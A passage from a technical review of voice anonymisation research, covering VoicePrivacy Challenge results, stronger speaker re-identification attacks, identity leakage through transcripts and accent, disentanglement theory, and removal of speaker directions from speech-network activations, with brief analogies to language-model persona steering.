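The target was always a man from southern England, and the team varied one characteristic of the source speaker at a time. In a collection recorded in everyday surroundings, L was 1.10 when the source matched the target's group, 2.72 when the source was aged 50 to 56, 3.03 when the source had a Scottish accent and 6.53 when the source was a woman. L was 2.08 when the source was recorded in a car instead of an office, so the content features evidently carried some information about the recording conditions, as the codec's speech part did.

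In a second set of recordings, where people read sentences in cleaner conditions, L was only 1.17 for a woman and 1.12 for a Scottish accent, so the ranking of characteristics may not generalise. Each comparison used one pair of speakers from small groups, some with only two to four people, and all used the same vocoder (the network that produces the final sound). Wellington and colleagues also warn that converting between genders adds distortion, which could explain some of the effect.

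The paper calls its test a worst case because it measured similarity with the same speaker encoder that the converter uses. But an attacker would train the encoder to find the source speaker in converted speech, which nobody had done here.

### Scoring an attacker

Research on speech privacy measures leakage by having an attacker try to identify the speaker. The attacker's recogniser gives each pair of recordings a score, and the attacker accepts the pair as the same person if the score reaches a threshold θ. Some same-speaker pairs will fall short (misses), and some different-speaker pairs will pass (false alarms). Raising θ produces more misses and fewer false alarms. If θ* is the threshold at which the two rates meet, then

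EER = P_miss(θ*) = P_fa(θ*).

Suppose an attacker scores fifteen pairs. The five same-speaker pairs get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The ten different-speaker pairs get 0.75, 0.65, 0.5, 0.45, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs rejected | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
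| 0.72 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The EER is 20%. A weaker recogniser scoring the same fifteen pairs might give the same-speaker pairs 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and score four of the different-speaker pairs above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, it would reject two of the five same-speaker pairs and accept four of the ten different-speaker pairs, so its EER would be 40%. The same recordings would look twice as private because the recogniser was weaker.

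For an anonymiser, a high EER is good, and 50% means that the attacker does no better than chance. In the ACE-VC test, a low EER was good because the recogniser tested whether the converted speech matched the target speaker.

### The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge

The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a series of competitions, begun in 2020, in which teams build systems that hide who is speaking. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report the results of the 2024 edition, which received 36 systems from 13 teams. A system had to make each recording sound like someone else while preserving the words and emotion. It also had to treat each recording independently, so that a user's recordings didn't all share a recognisable new voice. The exception was that a system could use the same new voice for every user.

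The organisers assumed a *semi-informed* attacker, who has the anonymiser but doesn't know the random choices it made for a particular recording. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the anonymiser on 104,014 recordings of 921 people, and train a speaker recogniser on the output.
2. Anonymise several known recordings of each person of interest, and average their embeddings.
3. Compare each average with the embedding of an anonymised recording whose speaker is unknown.

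The retraining matters because the recogniser can learn which traces of a voice the anonymiser leaves behind. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) had already made this point using results from the 2020 edition. It notes that an attacker who adapts to the anonymisation does better, even though the reported EER of over 50% looks like complete success for the anonymiser.

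The 2024 test had 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. The table gives results for some of the systems. Emotion recall is how often a classifier correctly recognises each of four emotions, averaged across the four, so guessing would score 25%.

| System | Method | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recordings | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
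| B2 | Shifts the resonances of the voice | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| B1 | Replaces the speaker embedding | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| T8-2 | Replaces each frame with similar frames from another speaker | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| T9 | Blends features from several speakers, then adds the source's emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec with separate speaker, content and emotion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
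| T8-5 | Chooses at random between T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

B2 changed the voice enough to damage the words, but the retrained attacker identified speakers as easily as from untouched recordings. B1, which is closer to the converters in the previous section, splits speech into content, pitch and a speaker embedding. It then replaces the embedding with an average of 100 voices chosen from the 200 least like the source. The EER rose by only 1.5 points, so the speaker must have remained recognisable from the content and pitch, or from the replacement embedding, which is chosen based on the original voice.

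T8-1 came close to perfect anonymity by passing on only text, but it lost nearly all the emotion. Most other systems traded some anonymity for emotion, or the reverse. T10-2 seems to have the best combination, but its team did not anonymise the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER.

T8-5 has an overall EER of 41.3%, but it sends 40% of recordings through T8-2, which has an EER of 6.9% on its own, and the rest through T8-1. That 40% may therefore be much easier to identify than the overall rate suggests. Tomashenko and colleagues themselves note that the EER describes average performance at one threshold and can conceal people who remain easy to recognise.

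The EER is also not the chance that a particular identification is right or wrong. At an EER of 40%, an attacker in this test would accept about 598 same-speaker pairs and 8,261 different-speaker pairs, so about one in fifteen accepted pairs would be correct. At 25%, about one in eight would be.

### Stronger attacks on the same systems

The organisers then ran a competition in which teams attacked the anonymisers instead of building them. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the standard attacker was not the strongest possible. It ignored similarities in what people said and how each system picked its replacement voices, and it relied on a recogniser that others outperformed. New teams could attack seven of the anonymisers using the original and anonymised training recordings, a description of each system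 and, where available, its software.

Eleven teams submitted attacks. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 points, or by 25% to 44% of its starting value, depending on the anonymiser. The last column shows the final EERs that these two ranges allow for each system.

| System | Method | EER, standard attacker | EER, best attack (implied range) |
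|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Phonetic transcript, altered pitch, artificial speaker | 27.3% | 15–20% |
| B4 | Language model over codec tokens | 30.3% | 17–23% |
| B5 | Quantised content, original pitch | 34.3% | 19–26% |
| T8-5 | Random choice between two methods | 41.3% | 23–31% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec with separate factors | 40.4% | 23–30% |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 25–32% |
| T25-1 | Quantised content, style from another speaker | 42.1% | 24–32% |

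*Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) reports the most effective attack on T8-5, which lowered that system's equal error rate (EER) by 14.71 points to about 26%. The same work lowered the EER of T10-2 from 41.10% to 32.23%, averaged over the development and test recordings, and a different team's attack lowered it further.

That other team had the best attack on every system except T8-5. It took a speaker recogniser already trained on a large collection of ordinary speech and adapted it to the anonymised recordings. This is a fairly ordinary method, and it didn't rely on a flaw specific to one anonymiser. The stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the anonymisers, so the standard attacker could not reliably show even which system was safest.

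It is not entirely clear how much protection remained. The 2025 summary says that the best anonymisers kept an EER above 25% and calls this moderate protection. The 2026 paper's discussion reports an EER of 20% or more for all the attacked systems, but its conclusion reports less than 20% for the four strongest. The figure in the conclusion does not fit the published reductions, because a cut of 44% would leave each of those four above 22%.

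In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues (2026) replace the standard attacker with a stronger one, built on a network trained on 94,000 hours of speech. They train it further on about 9,000 hours of converted voices, then adapt it to each anonymiser. They also add comparisons between men and women, because an attacker doesn't know whether the anonymiser has changed the speaker's gender. This almost doubles the number of different-speaker pairs, so the new EERs will not be directly comparable with those from 2024.

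Even these attackers make little use of some cues. The 2026 report on the 2024 challenge cites work that identified people from the lengths of their speech sounds, and *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) shows that an accent that remains after anonymisation can help identify the speaker.

### What a leakage score can establish

The Attacker Challenge defines the privacy of a system as the lowest error rate among all attackers:

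privacy = min over all attackers A of EER(A).

Researchers can test only some of the possible attackers, and testing more can only lower the lowest EER they find or leave it unchanged. A measured EER is therefore an upper bound on privacy, and the measured leakage is a lower bound on the true leakage. Grundhuber and Habets say the same of their probes, which they deliberately kept simple. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) likewise warns that an estimate of privacy can depend as much on the recogniser as on the anonymiser. It instead measures how many bits an attacker learns about a speaker's identity from that speaker's rank in a list of candidates. This describes the risk more fully than a single threshold can, but the ranking still depends on the recogniser or other features used to produce it.

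The bound holds only if the test is sound. A classifier scored on its own training recordings, as AutoVC's was, can score well by memorising them rather than by detecting leakage, and with few recordings the score can be too high by luck. A failure to find leakage needs more caution, because the test may be weak. The same applies when a language model's benchmark score stays level after someone edits its persona. The benchmark, like the standard attacker, may be a weak test, so the level score shows only that its questions did not detect any damage.

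Probes can also mislead in the opposite direction by finding information that the system never uses, like the room information that the codec's decoder ignores. A probe's score is a lower bound on what a code contains, but it may still overstate what reaches the output. Finding out what the system uses requires changing the suspect information and checking whether the output changes, as the VQMIVC paper did by swapping speaker vectors. Which test matters more depends on what people will have access to. If a company releases only the sound, attackers have only the sound to work from, but storing or sharing the codes exposes the unused information as well.

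## What happens when one factor predicts another?

An anonymiser that keeps only a transcript, like T8-1 in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, can still leak a speaker's identity, because words can identify people who talk about different things. This leakage comes from the data, and no system that keeps the words can remove it.

### Identifying readers by their books

*Content Leakage in Librispeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar transcribe-and-resynthesise system on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that researchers commonly use to evaluate anonymisers. The system discards the reader's timbre, pitch contour and timing. An earlier evaluation with the Challenge's own recogniser had measured an EER of 48.2% for such a system, close to perfect privacy. Franzreb and colleagues used a version of that recogniser with twice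 as many channels (the features it computes at each layer), trained it on the resynthesised speech, and got an EER of 34.8%.

They attribute the result to the books, since LibriSpeech readers usually read from different ones and a reader's vocabulary can identify them. The easiest reader to identify, number 3570, had an individual EER of 7.9% and was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, from 1899. To check this explanation, they converted the transcripts into phones (individual speech sounds) and counted how often each reader's text used each of the 39 phones. They report a correlation of 0.59 between how unusual a reader's mix of phones was and that reader's EER. The correlation is presumably negative, since they take readers with unusual mixes to be easier to identify, and reader 3570 had the most unusual mix.

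Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) had reached the same conclusion in *You Are What You Say* without using any sound. They noticed that three anonymisers with very different designs all failed to hide the same two readers. They then trained BERT, a language model, to recognise LibriSpeech readers from correct transcripts. Its mean EER was about 35%, but it was 1.6% for one of the two readers, apparently because of words like "church", "Vatican" and "heretics", and 16.8% for the other, whose text was about food. Reader 3570 had an EER of 4.1%. But only 10 of the 58 readers had an EER below 20%, so the average combines a few people who are very easy to identify with many who are not.

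### Separating the words from the timing

The synthetic voice has its own timing, which the text might influence, so the recogniser could have been using durations instead of words. To find out, Franzreb and colleagues replaced the spectrogram with a table that has a row for each possible phone and a column for each phone spoken:

R(i, t) = d(t) if the phone at position t is phone i, and 0 otherwise,

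where d(t) is the phone's duration. In a further version they set every duration to 1, which leaves only the sequence of phones.

| Speech | What the recogniser receives | EER, original | EER, resynthesised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Spectrogram | 0.4% | 34.8% |
| LibriSpeech | Phones and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% |
| LibriSpeech | Phones only | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| EdAcc | Spectrogram | 6.5% | 45.9% |
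| EdAcc | Phones and durations | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| EdAcc | Phones only | 42.1% | 48.5% |

On resynthesised LibriSpeech, the attack worked slightly better with the phones alone than with the full spectrogram, so the sequence of sounds is enough to explain all the identification.

On the original recordings, durations did help. This bears on an earlier attack from *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2025), which introduced this kind of table. The attack targeted B3, an anonymiser that keeps the original timing, and reached an EER of 3.9% with eight recordings on each side of the comparison. Some of that success probably came from the books being read, because the table also contains the phone sequence and the attack was tested on LibriSpeech, but the paper attributes it to timing.

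EdAcc is a collection of spontaneous conversations between people with a wide range of English accents. Resynthesised EdAcc speech gave an EER of 45.9%, or 43.3% when the recogniser was also trained on EdAcc recordings. Franzreb and colleagues conclude that the content of EdAcc speech cannot be used to identify speakers. I think that is slightly too strong, because 43.3% is still below the chance level of 50%. The recognisers were also worse at identifying EdAcc speakers from untouched recordings, so a weaker attack may explain part of the difference between the two collections.

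### The floor on leakage

Let S be the speaker, C the words, and Y the edited recording. If a listener can recover the words from Y, the information that Y carries about the speaker splits into two parts:

I(S; Y) = I(S; C) + I(S; Y | C)

Here I is mutual information, the quantity that VQMIVC penalises. The first term on the right measures how much the words alone reveal about the speaker, and it depends only on the data. The second measures how much the rest of the recording adds for someone who already knows the words, and the system can change this term. Neither term can be negative, so even a perfect voice disguise, which reduces the second to zero, cannot bring the total below I(S; C). An attacker can always transcribe the recording and ignore the sound.

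Suppose a recording comes from one of four equally likely people, so identifying the speaker takes 2 bits of information. If two of them only discuss cooking and the other two only discuss history, the words supply 1 bit and narrow the candidates to two. If each person has a separate subject, the words supply both bits, and disguising the voice doesn't hide who is speaking. If all four choose their subjects at random from the same list and phrase things alike, the words supply no bits, so disguising the voice could hide the speaker completely.

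Franzreb and colleagues describe their system's score as the upper bound on achievable privacy for LibriSpeech. They are right that a minimum level of leakage sets a maximum EER, but the value of that maximum depends on the attacker. Their phones-only recogniser lowered it from 34.8% to 32.3%, and a recogniser that understood the text better might lower it further. This also gives reason to doubt the Challenge's scores of 40% or more on LibriSpeech, because an attacker who used the text should have done better unless those anonymisers garbled the words.

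The floor limits what an edit can hide, but a converter can still change the voice. It can make reader 3570's chapter sound entirely like someone else, even though the text still suggests who recorded it. Voice and words can therefore be causally separable without being statistically independent. If a classifier finds the speaker in a content code, it may be relying on what the person talks about, which would not be a fault in the encoder.

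### More speech raises the floor

People's choice of words can identify them even in ordinary conversation. In *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) used transcripts of ten-minute phone calls in which strangers discussed an assigned topic. They evaluated models by AUC, the chance that a same-speaker pair of transcripts gets a higher score than a different-speaker pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

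LUAR, a model trained to recognise the authors of Reddit comments, scored 0.80 at judging whether two call transcripts came from the same speaker when the test did not control for topic. It scored 0.71 when same-speaker pairs had different topics and different-speaker pairs shared one, and 0.55 when the different-speaker pairs were the two sides of a single call. Much of its apparent ability to recognise speakers therefore came from topic. But a classifier trained on LUAR's output, using pairs with no topic control, scored 0.82 and 0.75 on the two controlled tests. Topic could hardly have helped on those tests, so people's style of speaking must also identify them to some extent.

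Speakers become easier to identify from their words as they say more. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, anonymised calls from the same collection and attacked them using automatic transcripts. The EER fell from 39.6% with five utterances on each side to 28.2% with fifteen. An attacker that used only the sound, and had trained only on ordinary speech, did worse, with an EER of 37.6% at fifteen utterances. The best audio attacker trained on anonymised speech, however, reached 7.0%. This anonymiser evidently leaked far more through the sound than through the words, but even if that were fixed, an attacker could still use the transcript.

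### Accent belongs partly to both factors

Accent is a property of the speaker, but it also determines how words are pronounced, so an anonymiser that keeps the pronunciation may keep the accent. *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026) tested five anonymisers with an existing classifier that distinguishes three broad groups of accents. The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on the original speech and between 0.51 and 0.78 after anonymisation. One system, SHADOW, had an EER of 45.4% when speaker recognisers compared original with anonymised speech, which suggests strong privacy. Yet the AUC on its output was still 0.71 for accent and 0.96 for the speaker's sex, compared with 0.97 for sex on the original speech. PHORTRESS hid accent completely, but speech recognisers got 70% of its words wrong.

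Hiding an accent need not be that destructive. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, a classifier choosing among 13 accents was right 57% of the time on original speech, 28% after the codec-based anonymiser B4, and 8%, or chance, after B5. A version of B4 that also gave the sound generator the spelled-out transcript lowered B4's 28% to 18%. The transcript may have encouraged standard pronunciation, but this version also used a different generator.

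The results for single accents need careful interpretation. After B3, the classifier still labelled 67% of Canadian recordings correctly, but B3 tends to give everyone a North American accent, so the classifier would do well on Canadian recordings even if B3 had completely removed the speakers' own accents.

Word choice carries some information about accent. In the resynthesised EdAcc speech, Irish, American and Jamaican speakers were easier to pick out from all the speakers (EERs of about 42%) than from others with the same accent (above 47%). Franzreb and colleagues suggest that people with the same accent share a vocabulary. The accent groups are small, some perhaps with only three speakers, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the formula. Removing the accent from the sound would still leave the information about accent in the vocabulary.

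### Choosing data in which the factors vary independently

One remedy is to collect speech in which the words do not predict the speaker. I(S; C) is then zero, so any remaining leakage comes from the system. Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, applied the same idea to prosody by generating synthetic speech with every combination of speaker, text and speaking style. A representation that identifies the style across all these combinations cannot be relying on particular speakers or sentences.

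With natural conversation, researchers can only match recordings after the fact, and matching can introduce a new correlation. In the hardest test by Aggazzotti and colleagues, pairs of different speakers came from the same call, so their transcripts shared 20.3% of their nouns. Pairs from one speaker covered two topics and shared 11.2%. A classifier built on SBERT, a model of sentence meaning, reached an AUC of 0.94 on this test after training on similar pairs, but 0.53 on pairs without topic control. It had probably learned to treat similar subject matter as a sign of different speakers.

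Better data makes tests of an anonymiser fairer, and training on it can keep a system from learning the correlation. But it does not protect people whose words actually identify them. Someone who talks about the same unusual subject on every call is still easy to identify, even if the anonymiser scores well on EdAcc.

### Redefining the factor

The other remedy is to change what counts as content. Someone editing a physicist persona would similarly have to decide whether knowing physics is part of the persona. The VoicePrivacy Challenge preserves the speaker's words, but *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) preserves only their meaning and treats the wording as part of the speaker's identity. A language model paraphrases the transcript, usually several utterances at a time, and replaces personal details before a synthetic voice reads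 it.

Paraphrasing reduced a text-based attacker's performance to around chance, but it also changed what people said. On one measure of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, GPT-5's paraphrases scored 0.74, and those from small models that failed to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. GPT-5 also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6.

The privacy result has two limits. The attacker had not trained on paraphrased text. The same-speaker pairs also always had different assigned topics, so the test could not show whether people remain identifiable by what they talk about. Paraphrasing a text doesn't change its topic. The new definition therefore reduces the least that a text must reveal about its speaker from what the wording reveals to what the meaning reveals, which may not be zero.

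Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, redefine prosody in a similar way. Average pitch is a strong clue to who is speaking, so they subtract each speaker's average from the pitch values that their encoder learns to predict. They also train the encoder against a speaker classifier, using a reversed gradient. Together, the two steps cut speaker identification from 41% to 14%. Detection of phrase boundaries stayed at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and detection of stressed syllables went from 0.86 to 0.85. Subtracting the average did not help by itself, and training against the classifier alone left identification at 22% and lowered the phrase-boundary score to 0.73.

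Prosody lost so little here partly because these tasks depend on how pitch changes within a sentence, which average pitch barely affects. Performance might have dropped more on a task that depended on the speaker's usual pitch. Everson and Ostendorf also warn that their method assumes an attacker has little speech from each person, and that a recogniser with more speech might still identify the speaker.

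## When can factors be recovered from data at all?

Even if the words in a collection of speech were unrelated to who spoke them, a network might not learn to separate the words from the speaker, because many different splits can fit the same data equally well.

### Independent factors are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for *unsupervised* learning, where a network sees only the data and no labels for the factors behind it. Their theorem supposes that some process generates the data from two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, so that the joint density is a product:

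p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d)

Infinitely many invertible functions f then give new variables ẑ = f(z) with exactly the same distribution as z, although every ẑᵢ depends on every zⱼ (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). A process that starts from ẑ, undoes f and then continues as before produces identical data, so no method that uses only the data can determine which set of variables is the true one.

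The simplest case has two independent factors that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for variables of this kind means they are independent. In a scatter plot, the original factors form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation.

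Suppose z₁ is how deep a voice is and z₂ is how fast the person talks. A speaker at (1, 1) has the new coordinates (1.41, 0). If the voice deepens to 2 and the speed stays the same, the new coordinates become (2.12, −0.71), so both change. A network that learned ẑ would have two independent factors that account for every recording, but neither would be depth or speed, and editing either factor would change both depth and speed.

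The problem is easy to see with bell curves, but it also arises with other distributions. Two factors that are spread evenly between fixed limits fill a square, and rotating the square gives a diamond, which looks different. When the data is a linear mixture of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, statisticians can recover the factors. But neural networks can also learn curved functions. One such function stretches each side of the square into a bell curve, rotates the resulting round cloud, and squeezes it back into the square. The distribution is unchanged, but each coordinate now mixes both factors. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

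They conclude that the data alone cannot determine the split, not that separation is impossible in practice. Separation also requires *inductive biases*, which are built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others, and these assumptions have to be true of the data. AutoVC's speaker labels and narrow code are examples.

The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. They used six methods that encourage independent codes, each at six strengths, with 50 random starting points per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The team found no reliable way to tell good models from bad ones without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), their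 longer study, found that the measures of separation did not always agree.

### Pairs that share their content

Pairs of examples can supply the missing information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models each example as x = f(c, s), where c is its content and s is its style. It is paired with a second example, x̃ = f(c, s̃), that has the same content but a different style. Engineers usually make the second example by altering the first.

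A learned code ĉ *block-identifies* the content if

ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function h. The code then holds all the information about the content and nothing else. Its entries may mix the individual content variables in any way, so this is less than the full recovery of every factor that Locatello and colleagues considered. It would be enough for a voice converter, which needs the words as a whole and not a separate number for each property of them.

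To learn such a code, an encoder g minimises

L = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises differences between the codes of a pair, which pushes out anything that changes within pairs. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the codes are. Subtracting it stops the encoder from giving every example the same code, and rewards it for keeping all of the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the best possible encoder block-identifies the content, given unlimited data and these conditions:

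- The function f is smooth and invertible, so the data preserves everything about the content and the style.
- Every combination of content and style can occur.
- The content is exactly the same in both members of a pair.
- Every style variable changes in some pairs, and can move at least a little in any direction.
- The code has as many dimensions as the content.

Independence is not on the list. Content may influence style, as long as the pairs also show style changing while the content stays fixed.

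In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned code explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. It also explained 6% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, and 80% when they were correlated and content influenced style. The second figure was higher because content itself predicted style, just as the vocabulary of an audiobook can predict who is reading it, and not because the encoder had failed. Only the width of the code caused real leakage: a code with too many dimensions captured some style, because that raised the entropy, and a code with too few lost some content. The width of AutoVC's bottleneck had the same effects.

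ContentVec follows this scheme by training on altered copies of a recording. It has no explicit entropy term, but von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that pushing apart the codes of different examples approximates one.

Under this theory, anything the alterations never change counts as content, whether or not the designer wanted to keep it. This may be why ACE-VC, which altered only the pitch, left so much speaker information in its content code.

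Badly chosen alterations can also remove the factor that was meant to be kept. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object. When the only alteration was a random small crop, a classifier could identify the object from the code 14% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The code contained the background colour instead, which cropping preserves. When they distorted the colours as well, the classifier was right every time.

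Real data meets the conditions only roughly. The theorem assumes continuous variables, for example, but phones are distinct categories. For a language model, a suitable pair would be two equally good solutions to the same problem by different characters. Such pairs are harder to make than altered recordings, because changing the character may also change the quality of the solution.

### Separate directions in networks that nobody trained to separate them

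Researchers who look for persona directions start from a finished model and cannot redesign its training. The closest case in speech is *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023), which studied three networks that had learned to predict upcoming speech without labels. Two used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a network to pick the true future frame from a set of wrong ones. The third, APC, predicts the future frame directly. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the speaker and the phone vary independently in speech, so an efficient network might store them separately.

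They used recordings of 40 speakers and labels for 39 phones, and worked in four steps:

1. Average the activations of all frames from each speaker, which gives 40 averages, and do the same for each phone.
2. Apply *principal component analysis* to each set of averages. This finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on.
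3. Take the dot product of each speaker direction with each phone direction, ignoring the sign. A value of 0 means that they are perpendicular, and 1 means that they are the same.
4. Remove the speaker directions from every activation, one after another, by the same subtraction as in amnesic probing.

With only two speakers, the first two steps would give a single direction, the difference between two averages. Most persona directions are also differences between two averages. The method doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Liu and colleagues used labels to find the directions, which showed how the networks had arranged the information.

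In the larger CPC network, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of only 0.13 with their closest phone directions, with a maximum of 0.26. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space would also be close to perpendicular, so the removal test is stronger evidence. However, when the team averaged the frames for every combination of speaker and phone, two of the 13 main directions lined up with both speaker and phone directions. Those two mostly separated men from women but also carried some information about phones.

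After removing all 40 speaker directions, the team trained linear probes to identify the speaker and the phone from single frames.

| Network | Speaker error, before | Speaker error, after | Phone error, before | Phone error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, larger | 0.45% | 82.30% | 25.18% | 25.37% |
| CPC, smaller | 10.21% | 84.69% | 36.47% | 37.20% |
| APC | 15.47% | 85.47% | 36.29% | 36.75% |

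The method preserved almost all the phone information, which is impressive for something so simple. Liu and colleagues also say that it removes nearly all the speaker information, but that is an overstatement. The probe's 82.3% error rate means that it still identified the correct speaker in 17.7% of frames, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers. Each frame covers only 10 milliseconds, and an attacker with a whole sentence could combine hundreds of them. A non-linear probe might also find traces that a linear one can't use.

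The directions transferred only partly to new people. When the team learned them from 251 other speakers and removed the top 57, the speaker error for the larger CPC network was 65.5%, so the probe still identified the speaker about a third of the time. Subtracting each recording's average, which requires no speaker directions, raised the error slightly more, to 69.0%. But removing the directions was better for the content. The error in telling similar sounds apart across speakers fell from 4.11% to 3.80%, compared with 4.03% after subtracting averages.

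Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to six trained networks in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. They removed the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how much of the variance between phone averages remained each time. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if the speaker and phone directions are perpendicular. All six networks scored high, but a HuBERT network with random weights also scored fairly high in its last layers, so training doesn't account for all of the separation.

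Phone identification also tended to be more accurate in layers with more perpendicular directions, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five networks other than CPC. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages were spread over the available dimensions. Neither correlation shows that the geometry causes the accuracy.

### How much must be removed to hide a new speaker?

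Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) ran a stricter test on HuBERT in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They found the speaker directions using one group of 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on another 40. Before removal, a linear probe identified the speaker from 79.9% of frames. After removal by Liu and colleagues' method, the probe was still right on 54.3% of frames, compared with 2.7% by chance. The phone error rose only from 12.2% to 12.5%. In this test, most of the speaker information remained after removal, although the method preserved the content.

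They also tried LEACE, an erasure method which guarantees that no linear probe can find the factor in the data used to compute the erasure. The guarantee held when the probes used the same speakers. On new speakers, the probes still reached 54.4% accuracy, so LEACE did no better than the simpler method. The team then computed LEACE from 1,172 speakers and let it remove more of HuBERT's 768 dimensions.

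| Dimensions removed | Speaker accuracy | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing the first 100 dimensions eliminates most of the speaker information that the probe can use and barely raises the phone error. Removing enough to bring speaker accuracy close to chance triples the phone error. Whether HuBERT separates speaker from content therefore depends on how much speaker information must be removed. Removing 100 dimensions may be enough for voice conversion, but anonymisation may require far more.

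### Is a voice just a shift in the activations?

*Eta-WavLM* removes the speaker by assuming that a voice adds something to the activations that is constant throughout a recording. It writes each activation s of the speech network WavLM as

s = Aᵀd + b + η

where d is a list of 128 numbers that summarises the speaker's voice. The matrix A and the vector b come from a least-squares fit on nearly 1,000 hours of speech. The system subtracts the part that d predicts and keeps the remainder, η.

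A classifier choosing among ten speakers was right 82.3% of the time on the original activations and 55.7% on the remainder. Chance was 10%, so much of the speaker information remained, but the partial removal still improved voice conversion. For one target voice, the word error rate fell from 4.56% to 3.81%, and the output sounded less like the source speaker. The result depended on the summary d. With a weaker speaker encoder, the classifier was right 74.0% of the time on the remainder, and the word error rate rose to 4.94%, worse than with no removal.

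*LinearVC* tests more directly whether a shift is enough. It matches each frame of one speaker to the most similar frame of another, to get pairs with the same sound in different voices, and then fits a map from the first speaker to the second. The equal error rate below is for a recogniser distinguishing converted speech from the target speaker's real speech, so higher is better.

| Map allowed | Word error rate | Equal error rate |
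|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotation and reflection | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Any linear map | 5.4% | 31.8% |

All three maps preserved the words; the word error rate in the original recordings was 4.1%. The shift changed the voice considerably but did not make it sound much like the target. Steering in its simplest form is also a shift, so adding a vector could move a model away from its usual persona without producing the intended one. An unchanged benchmark score would not show whether the model had taken on the intended persona.

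Even a single linear map may be too simple. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) argues that one map cannot adapt to structure that varies between groups of sounds, so it uses several local maps. If a voice affects vowels and consonants differently, no single speaker direction can describe it fully.

### The same property in three positions

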